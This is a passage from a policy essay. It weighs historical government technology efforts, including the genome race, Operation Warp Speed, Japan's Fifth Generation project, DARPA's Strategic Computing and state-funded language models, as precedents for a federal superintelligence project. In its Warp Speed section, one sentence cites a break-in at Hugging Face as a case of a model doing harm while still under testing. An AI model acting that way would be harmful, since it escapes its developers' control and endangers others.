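A tie at the draft stage could mean that Celera had done in two years what had taken the government ten, or that it had refined the government's work. Celera's own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), acknowledges that the company combined its data with the public data, but doesn't state how much the public data contributed.

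In 2002 Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, who ran three of the largest public laboratories, argued that Celera had not produced an independent genome. Celera had downloaded the public sequence, cut it into 550-letter pieces and fed them to the computer with its own reads. It had cut the pieces at regular intervals so that each overlapped the next by half, whereas real shotgun fragments fall at random and leave gaps. Waterston and colleagues suspected that a computer could simply put such pieces back in their original order.

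They tested this on chromosome 22, which public scientists had already finished. A program rebuilt the chromosome from regular strips that covered it twice, with half of the sequence in pieces of at least 421,000 letters. The equivalent figure was only 11,000 for random fragments that covered it five times, about as much data as Celera had produced itself. They concluded that the shredded data still preserved the public assembly. Celera had also relied on public maps to place its pieces on the chromosomes.

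Within weeks, Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied with *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They objected that chromosome 22 is about 1% of the genome and was already in excellent condition, while most of the public data Celera had used was rough, in 677,708 separate pieces. When they repeated the test with chromosome 22 mixed into all the public data, and allowed for errors in the reads, the figure of 421,000 letters fell to about 20,000. They said the long-range order had come from Celera's 27 million paired reads. Half of Celera's published sequence lay in ordered stretches of more than 3.5 million letters, compared with less than 0.3 million for the public draft. They conceded that neither of their published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of their method.

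The best evidence came two years later, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues took a version that Celera had assembled in December 2001 from its own reads and a small amount of public data, and compared it with the public project's sequence, which was finished by then. The December version contained 92.7% of the finished sequence and agreed with it on order and direction 97% of the time. It also had more than 200,000 gaps, and large, nearly identical repeats remained a weakness of the method. Most of the team had worked for Celera, but the sequence they used for comparison was public and anyone could check it.

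Both sides were therefore partly right. Celera's method worked, and the company could probably have produced a useful draft by its original deadline of 2001 with very little help, well ahead of the public project's original schedule. But the genome it published in February 2001 combined its own data with the public project's. Venter had first planned to cover the genome ten times over and stopped at about five. He told Congress that paired reads had made the rest unnecessary, although the public data must also have made it easier to stop. Celera took nine months to sequence half the planned coverage, so the public data saved it roughly another nine.

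### Free every night or for a fee

At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the public project's scientists adopted a rule that laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the rule to biologists who studied a tiny worm and shared data daily to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Sulston and Waterston brought the practice to human genome sequencing, hoping it would also keep gene patents from holding back research.

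This rule was public-spirited, but voters had very little to do with it. It succeeded because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could insist on it. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in the project. The rule also conflicted with US federal policies meant to encourage scientists to patent and sell their discoveries. A public project can serve the public well without consulting it much, but that falls short of the democratic values in Altman's argument.

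Celera at first planned to release data every three months. When scientists on the public project complained, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts. In April 2000 he promised Congress that Celera would post the completed genome for free, with no restrictions on how scientists could use it. The terms in 2001 were stricter. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but users had to agree not to pass it on. Anyone who wanted to make a product from it had to negotiate a license. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

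### What the restrictions cost

The economist Heidi Williams realized that Celera's terms had created something close to an experiment. Celera held some genes under its contracts from 2001, but each became public as soon as the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003. In *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Williams (2012) compared 1,682 of these genes with 2,851 others also sequenced in 2001 that had been public from the start.

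| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Possible or confirmed link to a human trait | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table exaggerates the effect, because the public project had sequenced medically promising genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. To correct for this, Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, and she followed individual genes to see whether research increased once they became free. She also compared the Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier research didn't predict which genes came out first, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Research on the genes freed in 2003 stayed about a year behind for most of the decade.

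Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, though some of that work may have moved to other genes. Celera's entry may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, so she doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without the company. She suggests that the government might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and make the data free, which would still have rewarded the company for entering the race.

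A later study makes it harder to blame private ownership as such. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared human genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used differences in how strict patent examiners are. They found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. One likely reason is that a patent application makes the discovery public, whereas Celera's contracts controlled access to the data itself. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share Celera's data with her own graduate students.

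AI companies control access much as Celera did, through contracts and secrecy. The estimate of 20 to 30% doesn't apply to AI, since a gene sequence is a fixed fact and a model is a product that its owner can withdraw or change. But outside researchers usually need the company's permission to examine a leading model's weights. Williams's lump sum may also be useful for AI. The government is unlikely to want to publish the weights, but it could pay the labs to release safety methods and test results for everyone else to use.

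### With the positions reversed

Celera started eight years after the public project, and a federal AI project begun now would also start behind its rivals. But Celera caught up partly because the public project posted its results online every night, and the frontier labs do not share theirs that way.

Waterston and colleagues ended their paper with the line "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer." This was good advice for a genome, because nobody could do much harm with the sequence. The Harrises give nearly the opposite advice about AI, where a rival can copy each advance and use it. A federal superintelligence project would almost certainly be secret, so it would give up the openness that helped the public genome scientists coordinate their work and made their results so useful to others.

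The rush to a draft is also a worrying precedent. Under pressure from Celera, the public project lowered its immediate standard and announced success three years before it finished the sequence. This did no lasting harm because scientists could correct the errors later. A government that felt a rival catching up might be just as willing to accept incomplete alignment, and it might not be able to recall a superintelligence and fix it.

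The most transferable lesson is the value of having both public and private projects. Competition from Celera sped up the public project, and the public project limited Celera's power over its customers because every gene Celera held would be free within two years. A public developer working alongside the private AI labs could preserve both kinds of pressure, which merging the labs would end. It wouldn't have to finish first, but it would have to finish soon enough to give people an alternative to the winner's terms. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence became permanent, however, that alternative would arrive too late to be of much use.

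## Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The government and the companies worked together, unlike Celera and the public genome project, which were rivals. The government funded and coordinated the work and removed obstacles, while private companies developed and made the vaccines. President Trump announced the program on 15 May 2020, and Americans began receiving the first vaccine on 14 December. The program is an appealing precedent for people who want the government to speed up AI without running the labs.

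The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services ran the program together. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had overseen vaccines at the drug company GSK, and its chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, had managed the Army's supply chain. *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine* (Thiagaraj and Schulman, 2021) puts the budget at nearly $10 billion at first and $18 billion by the end of 2020.

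By the definition used here, Operation Warp Speed was roughly half a government project. Federal officials set the goal, controlled most of the money, and had the final say on how five of the six companies ran their trials. But the companies kept the rights to their vaccines and could sell them to other countries.

### Spending money to save time

Vaccine developers usually test a vaccine in animals, then in three phases of human trials, and prepare for mass production only when it looks likely to succeed. They work this way partly to limit their losses, since the later trials are very expensive, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Before 2020, nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in less than four years, according to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021). Warp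 Speed started the later steps early and had the government bear most of the loss if a vaccine failed.

Officials backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines contain mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions. Novavax's and Sanofi's vaccines contain the protein itself. GAO describes only the protein method as proven in licensed vaccines.

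The companies combined or overlapped trial phases, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials. All of them still collected safety data from a small group before testing thousands of people. Slaoui told BioCentury that the government supplied 20% to 40% of the trial sites through its research networks.

Meanwhile, factories began making vaccine doses that would be worthless if the vaccines weren't approved. This risked money rather than public safety, because nobody outside the trials received a dose until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the results. AI developers can't separate the two risks as easily. Building a data center early risks only money, but a model can do harm while developers are still testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

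The government also ordered 100 million doses from each company before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so each company had a guaranteed customer if its vaccine succeeded.

Federal officials then helped with shortages. One plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act to move 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the military lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants.

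The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, 210 days after the program's launch, and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective. Some of the work had begun before the launch, but both authorizations came less than a year after the virus's genetic code was published.

The other four vaccines came later or not at all. The FDA authorized Janssen's in February 2021, and health officials recommended pausing its use in April because of rare blood clots. The agency authorized Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's, although the government had agreed to buy $1.8 billion worth of Sanofi's. Novavax and Sanofi both used proven protein technology, so officials who had backed only that technology would have waited longest for a vaccine.

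### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer made the same kind of vaccine on very different terms, which GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes. Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, had designed the Pfizer vaccine.

| | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First federal development money | $430 million, April 2020 | None |
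| First order of 100 million doses | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | $1.95 billion, July 2020 |
| When the government paid for doses | As Moderna met milestones | After authorization, on delivery |
| Federal officials in the factories | Yes | No |
| Emergency authorization | 18 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |

A government order was enough for Pfizer, which finished first without federal development money, because it was one of the world's largest drug companies and could afford to lose its own money. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, also received federal development money and daily help, and it finished only a week after Pfizer.

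Pfizer received more than a purchase order from the US government, which also gave Pfizer's supply orders priority and helped plan distribution. Its partner BioNTech had funding from the German government, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2023) points out.

It is hard to tell how much the order itself sped up Pfizer. Slaoui said that 90% of Warp Speed's contribution to Pfizer was the financial incentive to take the risk. But he had helped run the program, and Pfizer had been developing the vaccine for months before it signed the contract. Even without the order, Pfizer could probably have counted on selling a working vaccine during a pandemic.

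Pfizer charged more per dose for carrying the risk of failure, receiving $19.50 compared with Moderna's $12.25. But Moderna could earn a bonus of $3 a dose if its vaccine was authorized by the end of January 2021. Including that bonus and the $430 million in development money, Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the government about $1.95 billion, roughly the same as Pfizer's. Moderna later received more development money. If both vaccines had failed, the government would have owed Pfizer nothing and lost much of what it had paid Moderna.

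The government also got less control over Pfizer. The other five companies agreed to let officials into their factories and accepted a clause that would let another manufacturer make the vaccine for the government if they stopped producing it, but Pfizer did not agree to either term.

### The research that came first

The United States spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA Covid vaccines between 1985 and March 2022, according to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023). Of this, $29.2 billion went to buying vaccines, including doses for other countries. Only $337 million, about 1%, was spent before the pandemic, but it funded much of the necessary science.

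Lalani and colleagues identify four essential inventions behind mRNA vaccines. Researchers in Canada used Canadian public money to develop a tiny fat particle that carries mRNA into cells. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania learned to modify mRNA so that it didn't provoke severe inflammation. Government and university scientists worked out which shape of the spike protein to target. Finally, companies turned mRNA into vaccines that were safe for people, and the Defense Department funded some of the early attempts. According to CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*, the researchers said Pfizer and BioNTech could not have made their vaccine without licensing technology from research funded by US taxpayers.

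*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. It attributes the two companies' success to their years of work on other diseases as well as government support. Warp Speed therefore shows how fast a government can help companies finish a technology that is nearly ready. If superintelligence mostly requires more computing power and engineering, a similar program might help a great deal. If it still requires basic discoveries, guaranteed orders won't produce them on schedule.

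The government may not keep paying for RNA vaccine research. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that growing scrutiny of this funding could threaten decades of progress.

### Missed targets and weak terms

Warp Speed was much better at developing vaccines than at producing and delivering them. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, vaccine companies had released 63.7 million. The Government Accountability Office found that vaccine development generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations, but that the program missed its production goal.

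By mid-January, 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. GAO had recommended in September 2020 that the government set a date for publishing a national distribution plan. Local officials later complained that they often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when. Slaoui defended leaving vaccination to the states but conceded that they might have needed more support. So some of the worst delays were in work that governments had kept for themselves, though hospitals were also coping with a surge of patients.

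Other critics think the public paid too much and got too few rights in return. The government paid an average of about $20.69 a dose for mRNA vaccines that cost an estimated $1 to $3 to manufacture, according to CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*. In 2023 Moderna's chief executive had to defend a planned price rise of nearly 400% before a Senate committee (Ramachandran 2023, *If Left Unchecked*). The clause about using another manufacturer didn't apply to price rises. *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* (Morten 2023) recommends tougher contracts and a nonprofit public developer.

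The complaint about the price during the emergency is weaker than the complaint about rights. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid vaccines prevented 1.1 million American deaths in their first year, so even $31.9 billion was a bargain. But the government had the most bargaining power before it paid, and it could have asked then for limits on later prices.

### A Warp Speed for AI

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes a government effort to develop an automated AI researcher that could fit ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, protect the labs from spies, and fund a few ambitious projects at startups and public laboratories. Laye is "certain" that this would succeed within a year, but he does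 not estimate how much time each measure would save.

Laye also describes a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They doubted that the government could directly manage a large AI project, because the researchers and leaders were already at private companies. They also worried that the labs couldn't protect themselves from foreign spies. Laye says the exercise "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project wasn't feasible, but eleven people's forecasts can't establish that.

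Warp Speed's main financial tools were money that companies could afford to lose and a guaranteed buyer. It isn't clear that the leading AI labs lack either. Warp Speed's $18 billion is about 6% of the private American AI investment that the Stanford index counted for 2025. Investors already pay for data centers before knowing how good the resulting models will be, much as the government paid for vaccine factories. If private investment stopped, federal funding would matter much more.

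The labs also have customers. OpenAI told the government in early 2025 that more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT. Some labs wanted more federal business. Anthropic, for example, asked for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Just Security. But the labs did not need the government as a customer before starting work. In this respect they resemble Pfizer, while a startup with an untested method might resemble Moderna.

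An advance purchase also needs a clear test of success. Pfizer's payment depended on FDA authorization, which depended on large trials. There is no agreed test for superintelligence.

Help with electricity and permits looks more useful. A new data center may need power lines and transformers that take years to arrive. Priority orders could move a lab up the queue, but they wouldn't increase the supply of transformers, so a hospital or factory might wait longer. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to help suppliers expand, which is slower but does increase the supply. Permits are harder than they were for vaccines because one federal agency gave the crucial permission in 2020, while states and local authorities control many of the approvals for power plants and data centers.

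The case for federal help is strongest on security. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that labs racing each other spend too little on protection from state-backed hackers because a lab that spent enough might fall behind, which it calls a market failure. Vaccine makers faced a similar problem before the pandemic. Novartis said ordinary sales alone couldn't justify a new way of making flu vaccine, so a federal agency helped pay for the factory. Public money could likewise pay for security that benefits the country more than the company. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to partner with the labs and fund research on AI security and on checking that systems are reliable.

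The government would need experts who could judge what it was buying. In 2020 it had the FDA, its own vaccine scientists, and the agency that had funded Novartis's factory and had been paying for emergency vaccines and drugs since 2006. In AI, technical expertise remains concentrated in a few companies and the government is "playing catch-up", according to CNAS (2025), a report from a defense think tank. IFP has since proposed at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and wants it to advise both senior officials and the labs. The money would pay for understanding AI rather than building it faster, and $84 million is less than half a percent of Warp Speed's budget.

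Operation Warp Speed offered Moderna a bonus for meeting a deadline, and a federal agency could similarly pay extra for an AI model if government hackers had tried and failed to steal its weights. But the bonus would have to be large compared with what a lab earns from its other customers. Pfizer could refuse to let federal officials into its factories because it didn't need federal development money, and a well-funded lab could do the same.

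## Government computing and AI programmes

Operation Warp Speed paid companies to finish a technology that was nearly ready. In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each funded efforts to build computers that could reason, but neither succeeded, and the technology turned out to be decades away. Governments have since paid for several language models, and in November 2025 the United States began the Genesis Mission. These computing and AI programmes are the closest technological precedents for a federal superintelligence project, though hardly any of them tried to beat the best private developers.

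### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to create a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations differed mainly in their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips, but the fifth would do something new by drawing conclusions from stored knowledge as well as calculating. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) described the project's ultimate goal as hardware and software for "the major computer applications of the next decade". The project was also supposed to raise Japan's prestige by showing that the country could do original research.

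Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Most were on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers to a central institute called ICOT, usually for three years.

ICOT committed to logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT based its software on the logic language Prolog and built special machines in which many processors drew inferences at once.

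Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI pioneer, and his colleagues found that Japan's Fifth Generation machines reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second. But ICOT built applications only as demonstrations, and nobody put them into regular use. The manufacturers lost interest because their customers saw little they wanted and few programmers outside the project used Prolog. In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times said the project had failed to meet many of its goals, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper judged that the approach had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's direction by 1992. Mass-produced processors had improved so quickly that few buyers needed a special machine for reasoning.

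David Warren, one of the foreign experts who evaluated the project, blamed its organization in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. He thought nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases and hardware deadlines. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible process, in which managers planned each of the three stages at the end of the previous one and set budgets according to results. Both accounts could be right, since managers could revise the next stage and still be committed to logic programming and special hardware for the whole decade.

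Other judgments were more favourable. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it "an outstanding success", though he had shared its vision of logic-based computing since 1979. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the goal was always basic research for the world's benefit, not industrial competitiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that computer manufacturers owned and staffed the project's institute. The project trained hundreds of engineers, and Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that it spread knowledge well but doubted that it could be a model for later projects.

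The Japanese program's largest effect may have been on other governments. Warren writes that the perceived threat from Japan stimulated Britain's Alvey program and an American industry consortium called MCC. It also helped persuade the Pentagon to start its own program. Like Germany in the race for the atomic bomb, Japan was feared but was not close to winning.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

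The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside researchers to work on risky technology for the American military. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion pursuing machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Its planners imagined machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person.

DARPA commissioned this history, then withdrew its support after a new office director decided that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. Duke University and Alex Roland covered the shortfall. Roland complains that the first contract for the book took eight months to settle, and that DARPA stays lean by contracting out its bureaucracy to other institutions. His grievance doesn't seem to have made the book one-sided, since he and Philip Shiman give the program credit for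 a good deal.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, designed the program as a pyramid. Chip-making services and other infrastructure formed the base, followed by microelectronics, new computer designs, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. DARPA had usually funded promising work in many separate areas, but this time it intended to advance all the layers together, so that each new chip would be ready when a computer needed it and each new computer would be ready when the software needed it.

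Kahn didn't want to promise particular products because he thought nobody could predict where the research would lead. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for a vague "technology base", so he sold the program by promising three military applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* describes them: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, software to help Navy commanders manage a battle, and a computerized assistant for Air Force fighter pilots.

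In 1986, DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million to Lockheed to develop a pilot's assistant as part of the program. The companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding on the next fighter. Their engineers planned five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Each would handle one task: planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, suggesting tactics or communicating with the pilot.

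In March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack, all in a simulated cockpit. The computing for a 30-minute flight took three hours. The engineers weren't worried because they expected faster computers by about 1990, and they were right. The Air Force wanted the system in aircraft within three years, but by around 1991 it was clear that this would not happen, and it never did. Some of the work was used in later systems.

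The Army's vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly, but DARPA ended the project long before it could cross a battlefield. The Navy had more success, and by the late 1980s it was using two of the battle-management programs extensively. A later application, DART, planned military transport in hours instead of days or weeks, and in 1990 it helped move an American army corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf.

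Speech recognition also made progress. By the fall of 1989 one system could recognize 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. The original plan had called for 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. At the start of the 1990s the systems still couldn't cope with a noisy, stressful environment.

### Why machine intelligence didn't arrive

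Roland and Shiman think the program failed at coordination, which was supposed to make it special. The shared goal gave many research projects a direction, but Roland and Shiman doubt that any goal could have solved the coordination problem. In an example from the Good Science Project, the team building the pilot's assistant needed smaller computers and better speech recognition, but other managers controlled that research and had no duty to follow the team's priorities.

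Management of DARPA's Strategic Computing program also kept changing. The agency had seven directors, one of them acting, during the program's ten years. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut its AI funding and merged the program's money with the rest of the office's budget. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored the AI funding after 1989 and separated the budgets again. Roland and Shiman call their chapter on this period "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". By 1990 the program had shrunk to two offices, and DARPA's director didn't mention it when he briefed Congress. Its best parts moved into high-performance computing, a new effort that dropped machine intelligence as a goal.

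Better management probably wouldn't have been enough. The planners thought that human-like machines would need to run ten billion instructions per second. In May 1991, a computer that Intel had developed with DARPA's money set a record of 8.6 billion calculations per second. Hardware close to the planned speed had arrived on time, but it did not produce human-like intelligence. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. At ten billion operations per second, that training would take more than 60 million years. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that it was too early for many of the program's goals, and this arithmetic supports that view.

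Private AI did no better in the same period. Dozens of American companies sold expert systems and the special computers to run them, and most had failed or switched to other businesses by the early 1990s. The two government programs therefore show that a deadline and a large budget can't make up for missing ideas, not that officials are slower than companies at building AI. Today's labs already have systems that talk, write software and prove theorems, so a federal project would start from a much better position. But if superintelligence still needs a basic discovery, a federal project could miss its deadline for the same reason, and so could the labs.

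### What public money did achieve in computing

Governments have a much better record when they pay for tools and research that others can use. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, created DARPA's computing office in 1962 because he wanted computers to extend human abilities. The agency paid to connect the first four computers of the ARPANET in 1969 and funded much of the early research behind the internet. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Jonathan Bowen wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved if it had supported networks instead of AI. He adds that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support. However, governments were paying Berners-Lee's salary through his job at CERN.

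Strategic Computing was most successful at this kind of work. It supported Mach, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University that let programs run across many processors. At least 150 sites were using Mach by 1990, and Apple later built parts of it into the operating systems of its computers and phones. Intel's record-breaking machine also began as research. DARPA planned it only to test new communication hardware and didn't want to pay for a production version, but scientists liked it so much that they raised money for one themselves. DARPA then contributed $9.3 million.

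Public money also sustained university AI research when investors had given up on it. Boehm was skeptical of AI when he arrived at DARPA but concluded that the field might not survive without the agency. In the 2000s DARPA ran prize races for driverless vehicles, which led to the first self-driving cars, and paid for a software assistant that became Apple's Siri. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton and others when few companies cared about their work on neural networks, which are the basis of every leading AI model today.

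The Department of Energy still leads in supercomputers for simulating things like nuclear weapons and the climate. In 2022 its Frontier machine at Oak Ridge became the first on the official world ranking to pass an exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second. Such machines could also train large AI models. Training GPT-4 would take about 230 days at a steady exaflop, or less in practice, because AI training can use faster, less precise arithmetic. However, hundreds of scientific teams share these machines, and companies have built much larger ones for AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the world's AI supercomputing power, up from 40% in 2019.

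Public computing projects can also run late. The department first planned Aurora, its machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for 2018. Intel, the main chip supplier, changed its plans, and the department asked for a far more powerful design. Scientists didn't get full access until 2025.

### Language models built with public money

Several governments have paid for language models of the kind that runs ChatGPT, and these can be compared with the best private models of the same date. The table uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The lag is the time between a private model first reaching a similar score and the release of the government-funded model. Compute figures are approximate, and the lags are rough estimates.

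| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Staff | MMLU score | Best private model then | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France) | July 2022 | 4 × 10²³ | Over 1,000 participants, mostly part-time | 39% | Google's PaLM, 69% | Over 2 years |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 14 named authors | About 70% | OpenAI's GPT-4, 86% | About 1 year |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 7 × 10²⁴ | Over 100 authors | 65–70% | OpenAI's GPT-5, over 90% | About 3 years |
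| AuroraGPT (United States) | In development since 2023 | About 10²³ for an early small model | Team led by Argonne | No comparable score | – | – |

The language model BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long workshop of researchers from more than 70 countries. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and France provided a public supercomputer near Paris for almost four months. BigScience wanted to give academics a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they could study in detail. BLOOM could write in 46 human languages, but it scored below GPT-3, which was two years older. Google's PaLM used about six times as much compute as BLOOM.

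Falcon came much closer to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, trained the largest version on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Its developers claimed that it was one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and a Google model. GPT-4 was clearly ahead, but a state institute with a small team and plenty of money had come within about a year of the leaders. Three of the 14 authors soon founded a startup, and the institute fell further behind as it turned to smaller models.

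The Swiss developers of Apertus, two public universities and the national supercomputing center, had different priorities. They published the training data and methods along with the model, and they left out websites whose owners had refused permission to AI companies. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. On some general tests it matched a similar-sized model that Meta had released in 2024, which would suggest a shorter lag, but it was weaker on factual knowledge. Training it took about a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was two and a half years older.

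AuroraGPT is the only American entry in the table. Argonne started the project to train models on scientific papers and data using its Aurora supercomputer. In 2023 Intel talked about a version with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but the early versions had about seven billion. Aurora was delivered late, which probably slowed the project.

Most of these projects never tried to build frontier models, so this comparison doesn't prove that governments can't. They were meant to produce models that scientists could inspect or that worked in neglected languages, and they had a small fraction of the leading companies' compute. Falcon is the best test because its sponsors did want to compete, and it suggests that funding can bring a government project close to the frontier for a while. None of these projects shows what a government could do with a frontier lab's budget,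 because no government is known to have tried.

### China's state laboratories and companies

China tried early to build advanced AI in state-backed laboratories. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute with government backing, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Only part of the model processed any given input, so the parameter count overstated its advantage over GPT-3. Few people outside research ever used it.

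China's leading models now come from companies. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and a startup called Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3. State laboratories, notably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still publish models but have rarely led the field. Some of their most useful contributions have been researchers, including those who worked on Wu Dao and went on to lead Moonshot and Zhipu AI, a prominent startup that began at Tsinghua University.

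These companies are less independent of the state than American labs generally are. Zhipu has taken investment from several city governments. In 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) and announced a much larger venture fund for AI and other advanced technology. Cities give startups vouchers for computing time, and some provinces cut electricity prices for data centers that use Chinese chips. Foreign analysts can't easily add all this up, because much of it passes through local funds that also invest for profit.

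China therefore looks closer to soft nationalization than to a Manhattan Project. Its government could order its best engineers into one laboratory, but so far it has left them in competing companies and made chips, power and capital cheaper for those companies. China's leaders may think that companies do this work better, which would somewhat support Altman's view. They may also care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching superintelligence, in which case their choice is less useful evidence for Washington.

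### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI, but the work it describes is more modest. The department must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, which researchers would use to train specialized scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

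The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The department announced 26 challenges in February 2026 and later raised the number to 33. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the new challenges included speeding up the design of weapons components.

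The order's legal basis is thin, because Trump relied on his general authority under the Constitution and the law and named no statute that authorizes the program. The order also provides no money and depends on what Congress appropriates. Under it, the department can only make agreements with willing partners and cannot take over a company or compel one to help. The order requires the department to settle who will own the resulting inventions. In practice, the research teams usually keep ownership and the government gets the right to use what they invent, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

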